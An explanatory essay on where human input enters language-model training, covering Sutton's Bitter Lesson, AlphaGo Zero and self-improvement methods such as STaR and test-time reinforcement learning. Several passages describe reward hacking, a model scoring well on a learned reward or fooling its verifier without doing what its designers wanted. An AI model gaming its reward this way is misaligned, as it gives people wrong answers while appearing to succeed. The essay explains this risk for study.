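# Self-Improving Language Models, Human Supervision and the Bitter Lesson

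## Where people enter the training of a language model

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model trained further to answer requests. To train the early chatbots, people wrote example answers and graded the models' outputs. Developers now rely increasingly on answers and grades that models produce. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which people only start the process, and the model then repeatedly gathers data, judges it and retrains itself. This raises the question of what people would still need to supply.

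Researchers have practical reasons to train models with less human input. Expert labels are expensive, and Yang and colleagues point out that a person's feedback may carry little information once the model is as good at the task as the person. Some researchers also argue from principle, citing Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which warns against building human knowledge into AI systems.

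Most AI companies publish little about their training, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage of training its Olmo 3 family of models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). An outsider can therefore find where somebody made a decision.

### One question through four stages

Take the question "A train leaves at 14:40 and the journey lasts 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" The right answer is 16:15.

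Before any training, people choose the architecture (the layout of the neural network) and the learning algorithm that adjusts it. Olmo 3 is a transformer, the usual design for language models, with either 7 or 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training changes. In pretraining, the network goes through a huge body of text and predicts each next token, a word or fragment of a word. The algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody grades the predictions, because the text already contains the right continuation. Pretraining produces a base model, which may well continue the train question with 16:15 but may also continue it with a question about a bus, since such questions often appear in lists of exercises.

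People influence even pretraining, through their choices of data and tests. Ettinger and colleagues assembled 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. They sorted the web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, judging quality with a classifier trained on collections the team had picked as good examples. One sampling schedule they illustrate drops the worst 40% of documents and includes the best 5% seven times. They used an automatic search to set the proportions of the topics. They trained many small models on different mixtures, scored each on a set of tests, and fitted a formula to predict the best mixture. The search put far more weight on science and software, but its result depended on the tests. When the team used tests that emphasised mathematics, coding or question answering, the search returned mixtures that favoured those skills.

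The choice of tests is a *human prior*, meaning anything people decide in advance that shapes what a model learns, such as rules, chosen data, labels or constraints. The term is broader than a prior in Bayesian statistics, which is a probability distribution. In this case, automating the mixture only moved the human prior from the proportions to the tests.

Models already write some of the text at this point. After pretraining, Olmo 3 goes through a shorter training stage of 100 billion tokens, more than half of them from sources the team labels synthetic, including mathematics problems, question-and-answer sets and written-out reasoning.

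The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, repeats the prediction exercise on requests paired with good responses. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write such responses for roughly 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A contractor facing the train question might write "95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so it arrives at 16:15." That sentence is *supervision*, a training signal that indicates which outputs are better. After enough examples, the model answers the question instead of adding questions about buses.

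Other models wrote many of the example responses for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, but people still decided what to discard. The filters removed responses with excessive repetition, mentions of other developers, and too many Chinese characters or "Chinese political values" in the reasoning. The last filter does not test for correctness, and the team could not have determined whether to use it from any amount of model-written data.

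Writing good answers is slow, and comparing them is quicker. This is the idea behind reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward: the model produces outputs, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose the fine-tuned model, sampled four times on the train question, produces these:

- a full answer: 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so the train arrives at 16:15
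- a bare answer: 16:15
- a chatty answer, which praises the question and explains at length that the train arrives at 16:35
- an evasive answer: it depends on the operator

A contractor ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor between four and nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of four yields six pairwise comparisons. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to give each output a number r that reproduces the comparisons. For each pair the training minimises

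loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the full answer scores one point above the bare one, the reward model predicts that a contractor will prefer it about 73% of the time. Once the reward model exists, it can score any number of fresh outputs without a contractor in the room. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train it, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. They also penalised the model for drifting too far from its fine-tuned version, to keep it from over-exploiting the reward model's errors.

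Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user requests something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritize helpfulness when ranking for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Such instructions are part of the *specification*, which states what people want the model to do through rules, examples or rewards. Even with detailed instructions, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

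Models can also replace people in comparing answers. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek had an existing model judge each pair of answers four times, in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues labelled every pair using one human judgement, that the bigger model usually reasons better, instead of having each pair judged. They took the preferred response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion. They then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, fine-tunes a model on such pairs without a separate reward model.

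The train question doesn't need a judge, since it has one right answer. A *verifier* is a procedure that checks whether an output is correct; here, a few lines of code could read off the final time and compare it with 16:15. The stored 16:15 is the *reference answer*. In the method that Guo and colleagues used, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm samples a group of answers to one question and computes for each

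advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

With a reward of 1 for the right time and 0 otherwise, the four answers above get 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the full and bare answers have an advantage of +1 and the other two have an advantage of −1. The update makes the first two more probable and the other two less probable. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, the model would learn nothing from them, so Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. Somebody therefore has to find questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

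Guo and colleagues applied this method directly to a base model, with no example answers, sampling 16 outputs per question. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls the approach the method of choice for eliciting reasoning, and describes its spread to tasks where a model grades answers against a written rubric. In experiments on such tasks, training with the grader that agreed best with the answer key did not always improve a model most. So the grading can apparently be somewhat inaccurate, but this finding doesn't show what the rubric should contain.

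The verifier gives the full and the bare answer the same score, though most people would probably rather read the full one. A reward model can instead give too much weight to style. If contractors tend to like a warm opening, the reward model will learn to score warmth, and training may then produce more answers like the chatty one, which gave the wrong time. That would be *reward hacking*, scoring well on the measured reward without doing what its designers wanted. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because they had seen this happen in large-scale training. They had no reliable rule for scoring answers to general requests, so they used preference-based rewards for those, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage.

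Developers combine the stages in different orders. Among the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning before preference optimization, and one line of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

People check the results throughout training. Ettinger and colleagues chose among candidate versions by comparing benchmark scores and then asking them informal "vibe-test" questions. This is a mild form of *oversight*, which means inspecting a model or its training with the power to correct or stop it. A stronger example is a developer who halts a training run after finding that the model has learned to fool its verifier.

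### The six human inputs

The stages above contain six kinds of human contribution:

1. The architecture and the learning algorithm.
2. The training text, including the filters and the proportions.
3. The choice of tasks, meaning which questions the model practises on. The reinforcement learning set for Olmo 3's reasoning version has about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.
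4. Labels or preferences: verdicts on particular outputs, like a contractor's ranking of the four train answers, and the example answers that people write.
5. The standard of a good answer, which is the rule behind the verdicts. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero it was a correct final answer in the required format.
6. Inspection with the power to stop.

The fourth and fifth are distinct, though easy to confuse. A developer who replaces every contractor with a model still has to tell that model what counts as better.

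Why doesn't removing one of these remove the others? The objective of reinforcement learning makes it fairly plain. Leaving out technical refinements, training looks for the parameters that maximise

the average of r(x, y), over questions x from a set P and answers y from the model.

P is the choice of tasks. The reward r encodes the standard and, if r is a learned reward model, the labels it was trained on. The model at the start of the run is a product of its architecture and training text, and the learning algorithm maximises the average reward. These are separate, so a developer can automate one and leave the rest unchanged. The expression has no term for inspection, which people must do separately because a model can earn a high average reward and still be one that nobody wants.

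DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a good test because its developers set out to remove human input. They suspected that "human-defined reasoning patterns" would limit what the model could discover, so they trained it without worked examples or human preferences. Human input remained in the architecture, the training text, the questions, the reference answers and the required format. The developers say the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, and people still had to arrange for the questions and the verifier. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer preprint of the same work, describes how a model wrote programs to generate test cases for programming contests and the team then filtered the cases against known correct and incorrect submissions. The verifier was partly machine-made, but it relied on solutions whose correctness somebody had already established.

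The team then found problems that the reward did not cover. The model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. On a test of following explicit instructions, the model met every instruction in only 46.6% of the prompts. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the team brought back human input. Annotators rewrote reasoning into a conversational style, a model imitated their rewrites, and people checked the results. The team also added a reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly worse at its tasks. The finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% on the instruction test.

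The mathematics score fell from 77.9% to 59.0% after the first round of rewritten examples, though further training raised it to 79.8% in the final model. Guo and colleagues attribute the fall to the small size of the example set. It also fits their suspicion about human reasoning patterns, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. They also allow that the raw reasoning may have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors." The case for removing example answers is therefore reasonably strong where a verifier exists, but weaker for writing and similar tasks, where Guo and colleagues had no reliable reward and went back to human annotation with only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

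The six inputs also differ in how much continuing work they need from people. A team can settle the architecture once, but each new batch of outputs needs new labels, and inspection continues throughout training. Yang and colleagues' definition of self-improvement requires the loop to run without ongoing human annotation or manual correction, but allows outside verifiers and teacher models inside it. A training run can therefore meet the definition even if people chose every question and wrote every reference answer before it began.

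## The Bitter Lesson and the human knowledge it warns against

The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero put most of their remaining human input in before training began. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, had argued in his short essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers should build in as little of their own knowledge as they can. People on both sides of the debate about supervision now cite the essay, so its wording matters.

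### Sutton's argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He writes that most researchers have worked as if their computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it begin to outperform the others.

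He supports this with four cases:

- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which means trying out huge numbers of possible continuations. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods that drew on human understanding of the game. They replied that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played.
- In Go, researchers spent enormous effort on using human knowledge to avoid search. About 20 years after the chess result, programs succeeded by combining search with learning from self-play, meaning games against themselves.
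- In speech recognition, some entrants to a competition in the 1970s used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, statistical models that infer a hidden sequence, such as the words spoken, from a recorded signal. Deep learning later went further the same way.
- In computer vision, researchers once programmed systems to look for edges or for shapes called generalized cylinders. Neural networks that build in only convolution (applying one small filter across the whole image) and a few similar assumptions now perform much better.

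Sutton concludes from this history that researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. He says this always helps in the short term and is satisfying, but in the long run it stops helping and can even hold back progress. In his account, the breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

He therefore advises researchers to stop building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects or symmetries, because the real complexity of such things is endless. He wants them to build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture that complexity.

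Many people who cite Sutton leave out his concession that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", though he adds that in practice they tend to. He gives three reasons: time spent on one is time not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it worse at using computation.

Some simple algebra, which is not Sutton's, shows why the third reason matters. Suppose a method's score is a + b log₁₀ C, where C is the amount of computation. Human knowledge raises a, the head start. If it also lowers b, the gain from each tenfold increase in computation, a more general method will eventually overtake the knowledge-based one. With a head start of 30 points and a disadvantage of 10 points per tenfold increase, the knowledge-based method leads until computation has grown a thousandfold.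 If the knowledge raises a without lowering b, the method keeps its lead however much computation grows. The only reason Sutton gives to avoid knowledge of that kind is the time it takes to build in.

### History, forecast and advice

The essay combines a claim about the past, a forecast and a recommendation, and different evidence would count against each.

The historical claim would be weaker if hand-built knowledge had kept winning in some field while computation grew, or if a famous victory for computation turned out to owe more to human design. Sutton chose four prominent cases and did not count the fields where hand-built knowledge kept winning, so his cases are weak evidence for a lesson about 70 years of AI research. Even chess is a mixed case, because search beat the attempts to copy human understanding, but people still put a good deal of chess knowledge into the programs that searched.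 *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, a 2017 DeepMind paper, describes earlier game programs as "highly tuned to their domain" and adds that adapting them to other problems would take significant human effort.

The forecast is that computation will continue to determine which methods succeed. Sutton has since distinguished this forecast from the history. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the lesson would still hold once AI systems could do AI research. Sutton replied that it was an empirical observation about one 70-year period, which "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years". The forecast would fail if computation stopped getting cheaper, if learning systems ran out of things to learn from, or if a method rich in human knowledge kept its lead over rivals with equal computing power.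 The forecast is hard to refute in practice because a defender can always say that the long run has not arrived yet.

The advice could be bad even if the history is accurate. A team that needs a working product this year may be right to take the head start. Some built-in knowledge may also have no effect on b. The natural test is to train systems with and without a given piece of human knowledge, at several levels of computation, and see whether the gap in performance closes. Comparing DeepMind's Go programs comes fairly close to this test.

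### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player at full-sized Go, learned first from human games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy network on 30 million positions from games on an online server. The network gives a probability to each legal move, and in positions it had not seen, it picked the human expert's move 57.0% of the time. The team then made a copy, had it play against earlier versions of itself, and reinforced the moves that led to wins. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

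They also needed a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When they trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result. Its error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. Human games could not provide enough independent positions, so the team used computation to generate 30 million, each from a different self-play game. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

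AlphaGo's policy network, however, still benefited from human knowledge in 2016. Inside the search, the network trained on human moves worked better than the stronger copy trained through self-play. Silver, Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

The next version removed the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started AlphaGo Zero from random play and repeated a cycle:

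1. Given a position, a single network produces move probabilities p and a prediction v of the result.
2. A search runs 1,600 simulations guided by p and v, and returns better move probabilities π.
3. The program plays both sides using π until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

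The first term pulls the prediction towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search found. The third, weighted by a constant c, keeps the parameters small. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger, which gives the network better move probabilities to train on.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This widely quoted result is a poor measure of what human games were worth, because the team had also redesigned the network. In separate tests, switching to a residual network, a newer design, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around another 600. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games.

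Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues made two better comparisons. In one, they trained a network of the same design as the self-taught player's to predict expert moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. Sutton's argument would lead us to expect this reversal, although the network trained on expert moves only imitated people and never practised.

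The other comparison was with AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and design as AlphaGo Zero but added human games and hand-made features of the board. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11 and was rated 327 points higher, at 5,185 to 4,858. Leaving out human knowledge of Go therefore apparently helped by a clear margin, though the match doesn't show how much of the gain came from leaving out the games and how much from leaving out the features. It also seems to have helped less than either of the two changes that people made to the network, but this ranking is rough because the figures come from different experiments.

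AlphaGo Zero still received some human knowledge, which lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) list as the legal moves in each position, the conditions that end a game, and the Tromp–Taylor scoring method that decides the winner. The 2017 chess and shogi paper introduced AlphaZero, a general version of the same program, and likewise says it had no domain knowledge "except the rules of the game". Popular accounts sometimes omit this exception. For example, Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, writes that AlphaZero learned without anyone teaching it the rules.

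The exception is important because the scoring rule is a perfect verifier. It needed only computation to produce a correct z for each of 4.9 million games. People had fully specified success in advance, in a few lines. The Go results are therefore good evidence that a system can do without human examples when it has such a rule, but they provide very little evidence about doing without the rule.

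### An early objection

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days. In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks (2019) argues that the celebrated systems still relied on human ingenuity, and that researchers had only moved it somewhere else, which he calls "sleight of hand". His first example is convolution, which people designed so that a network would recognise an object anywhere in an image. A network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation.

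Brooks's other main example is labelled data. He describes a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph sign. People would not make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in changing light. An engineer could build that ability into the network or collect enough labelled pictures for the network to learn it, but Brooks thinks the labels would put in just as much human knowledge.

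The best reply uses Sutton's concession that people do contribute something. He mentions convolution himself as one of the few things that modern vision systems build in. Patel later suggested to him that human tuning works but scales much worse than computation, and Sutton agreed. On this reading, the question is whether a human contribution has to grow along with the system. Researchers invented convolution once, and it serves a network of any size. In the terms used above, it raises *a* without lowering *b*. A reader who commented on Brooks's post made a similar point, that the trick is to encode knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions but not correct ones. The rules of Go are knowledge of this kind.

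This reply addresses convolution but not labels, which people have to keep producing as the training set grows. Olmo 3's pretraining data are a similar case, since people wrote much of that text.

Brooks also disputes the premise that computation will keep getting cheaper. He reports that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip going from one year to twenty, and he objects that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. If computation stops getting cheaper, Sutton loses his stated reason for the forecast. Companies can buy more chips instead of waiting for better ones, but Brooks would count that expense against the method. He and Sutton could both be right, because his objection here is mostly about whether the approach is worth its price, while Sutton's claim is about which approach performs best.

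### Whose knowledge?

Brooks's point about labels applies more strongly to language models, which learn from text that people wrote. Anna Rogers, a researcher in language processing, argues this in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). She distinguishes two readings of Sutton. The hard reading is that scale is all a researcher needs. The soft reading is that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. She doubts that many in her field hold the hard reading, and asks whether language models support even the soft one.

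Rogers's answer depends on whose knowledge Sutton meant. He wrote about researchers who use "their human knowledge of the domain", which leaves out the knowledge of everyone who wrote the training data. Rogers calls this a loophole. She argues that if depending on human knowledge is a weakness, depending on it through data should be one too, and scaling up language models has increased that dependence.

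Sutton's text supports both readings. He praises speech recognition systems for "learning on huge training sets", and people had to provide the speech in those sets. But he also wants agents that can discover as people do, not agents that contain "what we have discovered", and a model trained on internet text contains many human discoveries.

Rogers blames the comparison with games for the confusion. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, choose which positions to explore, and get equally reliable information from all of them. Developers of language models must take whatever text people have written, and its quality depends on what the writers were trying to achieve. Some developers select training data to raise scores on chosen benchmarks, which she compares to the old practice of writing rules by hand. The Olmo 3 team's search for a data mixture, which favoured whichever skills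 its tests emphasised, fits her description. She says that selecting data this way covers common cases well, but language has many rare ones, and nobody knows which of those the data has missed.

She also denies that model-written text avoids the dependence on human knowledge, because the model that writes it learned from that knowledge. This overlooks cases where a verifier exists. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote its own solutions, but the reference answers determined which ones training reinforced, so the process added information that the model's text alone did not contain. Her argument is much stronger for subjects with no such check. She comes close to making this distinction herself when she says that the dependence is unavoidable where human knowledge, and not only physics or abstract logic, is a large part of what the model has to represent. For example, a model cannot learn from self-play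 how people in a particular town address their elders, and the custom may change.

When Patel asked Sutton in 2025 whether language models are a case of the Bitter Lesson, Sutton called it "an interesting question." He said they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another approach that relied on human knowledge and lost out.

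Patel then asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience afterwards. Sutton agreed that this isn't bad in principle, but said that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad". His explanation, which he called speculation, was that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. The history of Go fits his claim, since AlphaGo started from human games and lost to a successor that did not. But AlphaGo reached superhuman strength first, and the same team built the successor within about two years, so the team does not seem to have been locked in for long.

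### The limits of human data

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which Sutton wrote with David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, gives several reasons to think that learning from human data will reach a limit (Silver and Sutton, 2025). Developers have used up most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will. New theorems and scientific discoveries are not in existing human data. Models that imitate human reasoning may also inherit its errors. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. People got past those ideas by making predictions and seeing them fail, and Silver and Sutton think that AI systems must do the same.

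They also argue that when an expert grades a model's proposal without trying it out, the model can't learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They therefore want rewards to come from the consequences of an action, such as exam results for a tutoring system, with users adjusting how the system combines such measurements. The argument about grading seems sound, though limited in scope. The claim about data is more of a conjecture, and they give no measurements to support their statement that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing".

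Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language, so that a program can check every step. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. This thousandfold expansion shows how far experience can go beyond the human data. But AlphaProof also started with human knowledge and then scaled, an approach that Sutton told Patel had always turned out badly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites".

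Patel also objected that language models further trained with reinforcement learning had by then won gold at the Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning than to learning about the empirical world. That may be right, but it would also make AlphaProof weaker evidence for what learning from experience will do in other fields.

Outside mathematics and games, gaining experience takes time and money and can be dangerous. Harris reports an exchange at a forum in Heidelberg where the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered letting a reinforcement learning system steer the proton beam at the Large Hadron Collider. A single mistake could melt the beam pipe. Her colleague Kyle Cranmer said the method suits problems where experiments are fast and practically free, but real experiments take time and money. Silver agreed that the method should be used where a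 system can learn from small mistakes before it makes big ones. Silver and Sutton note that earlier reinforcement learning systems never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones, and they concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

Silver is now attempting a direct test. His new laboratory aims to build a system that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining (Huang and Lin, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*). Huang and Lin's firm, Sequoia, is investing in the laboratory, and an investor's announcement is not evidence that the approach will work. If it did work, the system would be a far better answer to Rogers than any language model could be.

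### What the essay leaves open

Sutton's essay applies to fewer of the six human inputs than people often assume. AlphaGo Zero is a useful comparison because it comes very close to what he recommends.

| Human input | Sutton's essay | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and learning algorithm | Main target: build in general methods only | People designed the network, the search and the loss |
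| Training text or other data | Unclear: he praises huge training sets but rejects building in discoveries | No human games |
| Choice of tasks | Takes the task as given | People chose Go |
| Labels or preferences | No direct discussion | The scoring rule labels every game |
| Standard of a good answer | Takes the standard as given | People supplied the scoring rule |
| Inspection with the power to stop | No discussion | No intervention during training; people tested the results |

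Sutton had little need to say how success should be judged, because everyone agrees on what it means to win at chess or to transcribe a sentence correctly. He does not discuss who should set the goal when people disagree about it or when nobody can write it down. In the 2025 interview he told Patel that "the reward function is arbitrary": in chess it is winning, and for a squirrel it may involve getting nuts. He also said that without a goal there is no sense of better or worse. A general learning method can pursue any reward, so a person or process still has to choose one.

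## Self-improvement: learning from a model's own outputs

A language model that trains on its own answers needs a score to show which of them are worth learning from. A Go program that plays against itself gets its score from the rules of the game, but most requests to a language model have no comparable rules for scoring an answer. Self-improvement methods differ mainly in where they get this score.

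Yang and colleagues require the self-improvement loop to have *autonomy*, meaning that it runs without people, and *continuity*, meaning that it repeats and each round trains on material that earlier rounds produced. They write that self-improvement "is not a one-off refinement".

Self-improvement carries over to a model's later answers, unlike self-correction. A model that rereads its answer to the train question may find and fix a mistake, but its parameters stay the same, so it may make the same mistake again. Yang and colleagues do include self-correction in their larger system, as one stage that feeds the others.

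Distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, is harder to separate from self-improvement. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) tried both in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They trained Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on its own solutions, then trained an 8-billion-parameter version on the same solutions. The小 model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 5.0% to 33.4%, but it learned from a model that could already solve the problems. Since Yang and colleagues allow teacher models, a loop could meet their definition even if most of its progress came from a stronger teacher. Anyone assessing a claim of self-improvement should therefore check which model wrote the training data and which model scored it.

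### The loop

Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model gives output y to question x. Round t starts with the model πₜ and goes as follows:

1. **Sample.** For each question x, draw N outputs y₁, …, y_N from πₜ.
2. **Score.** Compute sᵢ = S(x, yᵢ) for each output.
3. **Select or weight.** Turn the scores into weights wᵢ.
4. **Update.** Adjust the parameters to increase the sum of wᵢ log π(yᵢ | x). The result is πₜ₊₁.
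5. **Repeat** with πₜ₊₁.

If outputs that pass a test get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0, the update is ordinary fine-tuning on the outputs that passed. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, the weight is the advantage, which can be negative. Direct preference optimization trains on pairs of outputs instead of weighting each output separately.

The model's probabilities determine which outputs it generates, but only S separates good outputs from bad ones. The four sources of S below range from answers that people wrote to answers that a computer calculates.

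### Reference answers

Models solve problems better when they write out their reasoning, but it is expensive to have people write thousands of examples of reasoning. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, needed only ten for their main test. STaR stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. The test, CommonsenseQA, consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as where you put your grapes just before checking out (in a grocery cart). The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Each round had four steps:

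1. The model reads the ten examples and a new question, then writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. If the answer matches the reference answer, the program keeps the reasoning.
3. If it doesn't match, the model gets the right answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. The program adds successful attempts to the training set with the hint deleted, as if the model had needed no help.
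4. The program fine-tunes the original GPT-J on everything it has kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Without the hints, the model trains only on its successes and learns nothing from the questions it fails, so the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions.

STaR reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, or 68.8% without the hints. The same model scored 60.0% when Zelikman and colleagues trained it to give answers directly, using all 9,741 training questions. Both methods used the same reference answers, so most of the difference presumably comes from the reasoning the model wrote for itself. GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after direct training. On GSM8K, STaR raised accuracy only from 5.8% to 10.7%, and the hints made little difference.

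The score doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. On a question with five options, a random guess is right about 20% of the time, and the program then keeps whatever reasoning came before it. Some of the reasoning it kept only asserted that the chosen option fitted the question. Sampling more randomly produced more correct answers, but also more correct answers with bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. On addition problems, the written working became nonsense. Zelikman and colleagues call filtering out bad reasoning an open problem. They also found that the loop needs a model that already gets some answers right, since GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not get started even on arithmetic.

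*EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline and reports that STaR often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. This seems to follow from training only on answers that turned out to be correct, since the model never sees an example of justified doubt.

### Agreement among samples

Zelikman and colleagues suggested that a majority vote among several attempts might replace the reference answer. Huang and colleagues tested this the same year. They sampled 32 solutions to each GSM8K training question from PaLM, found the most common final answer, and fine-tuned the model on every solution that reached it. They never checked whether that answer was right, and they describe it as "not necessarily a correct answer".

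After training, PaLM's accuracy with a single attempt at each test question rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, and its accuracy with a majority vote among 32 attempts rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. A single attempt after training was almost as accurate as a vote before it, so much of the improvement may come from the model learning to give in one attempt the answer it previously needed a vote to reach. The method works because the majority answer was correct more often when more of the 32 solutions agreed.

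People still wrote the questions and a few worked examples. When Huang and colleagues gave the model ten real questions and had it make up the rest, single-attempt accuracy reached 66.2%, so the invented questions were useful but worse than the real ones. They ran only one round of training, so their results don't show continuous self-improvement.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the vote as the model trains. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test questions without their answers. The model writes 64 solutions to a question, and the most common answer becomes the label. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. After an update on 32 of the solutions, the updated model writes new solutions for the next vote.

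Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, and none of the six models in the main comparison gained more than 5 points. Training on one mathematics benchmark also raised scores on the others, so the model was not just memorising the answers it had voted for. It would still be unfair to compare these scores with those of a model that has never seen the test questions.

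Zuo and colleagues found that a model trained on labels from a vote among its own answers can become more accurate than its first vote. In one run with a smaller model, the average accuracy of a single attempt ended more than 20 points above that of the initial vote. Each round uses a new vote, so the labels improve along with the model.

They can also get worse. Suppose a model answers the train question eight times. Five attempts treat 14:40 as the number 1440, add 95 to get 1535, and answer 15:35. Two give the correct 16:15, and one gives 16:05. This is what Group Relative Policy Optimization does with these answers when the label comes from the vote, and when it comes from a reference answer:

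| Answer | Samples | Reward by vote | Advantage by vote | Reward by reference answer | Advantage by reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:35 | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 16:15 | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 16:05 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.58 |

The vote makes the common mistake more probable and the correct answer less probable. The five matching answers would have received the same rewards if they had been right, because the calculation uses only the counts. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the popular wrong answer can then gain a larger share of the vote in each round.

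Voting amplifies whichever answer the model already gives most often. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, a vote among 64 samples is right about 95% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, the vote is right about 5% of the time. With more possible answers, the correct one can win with a much smaller share of the samples, as long as the errors are spread across different wrong answers.

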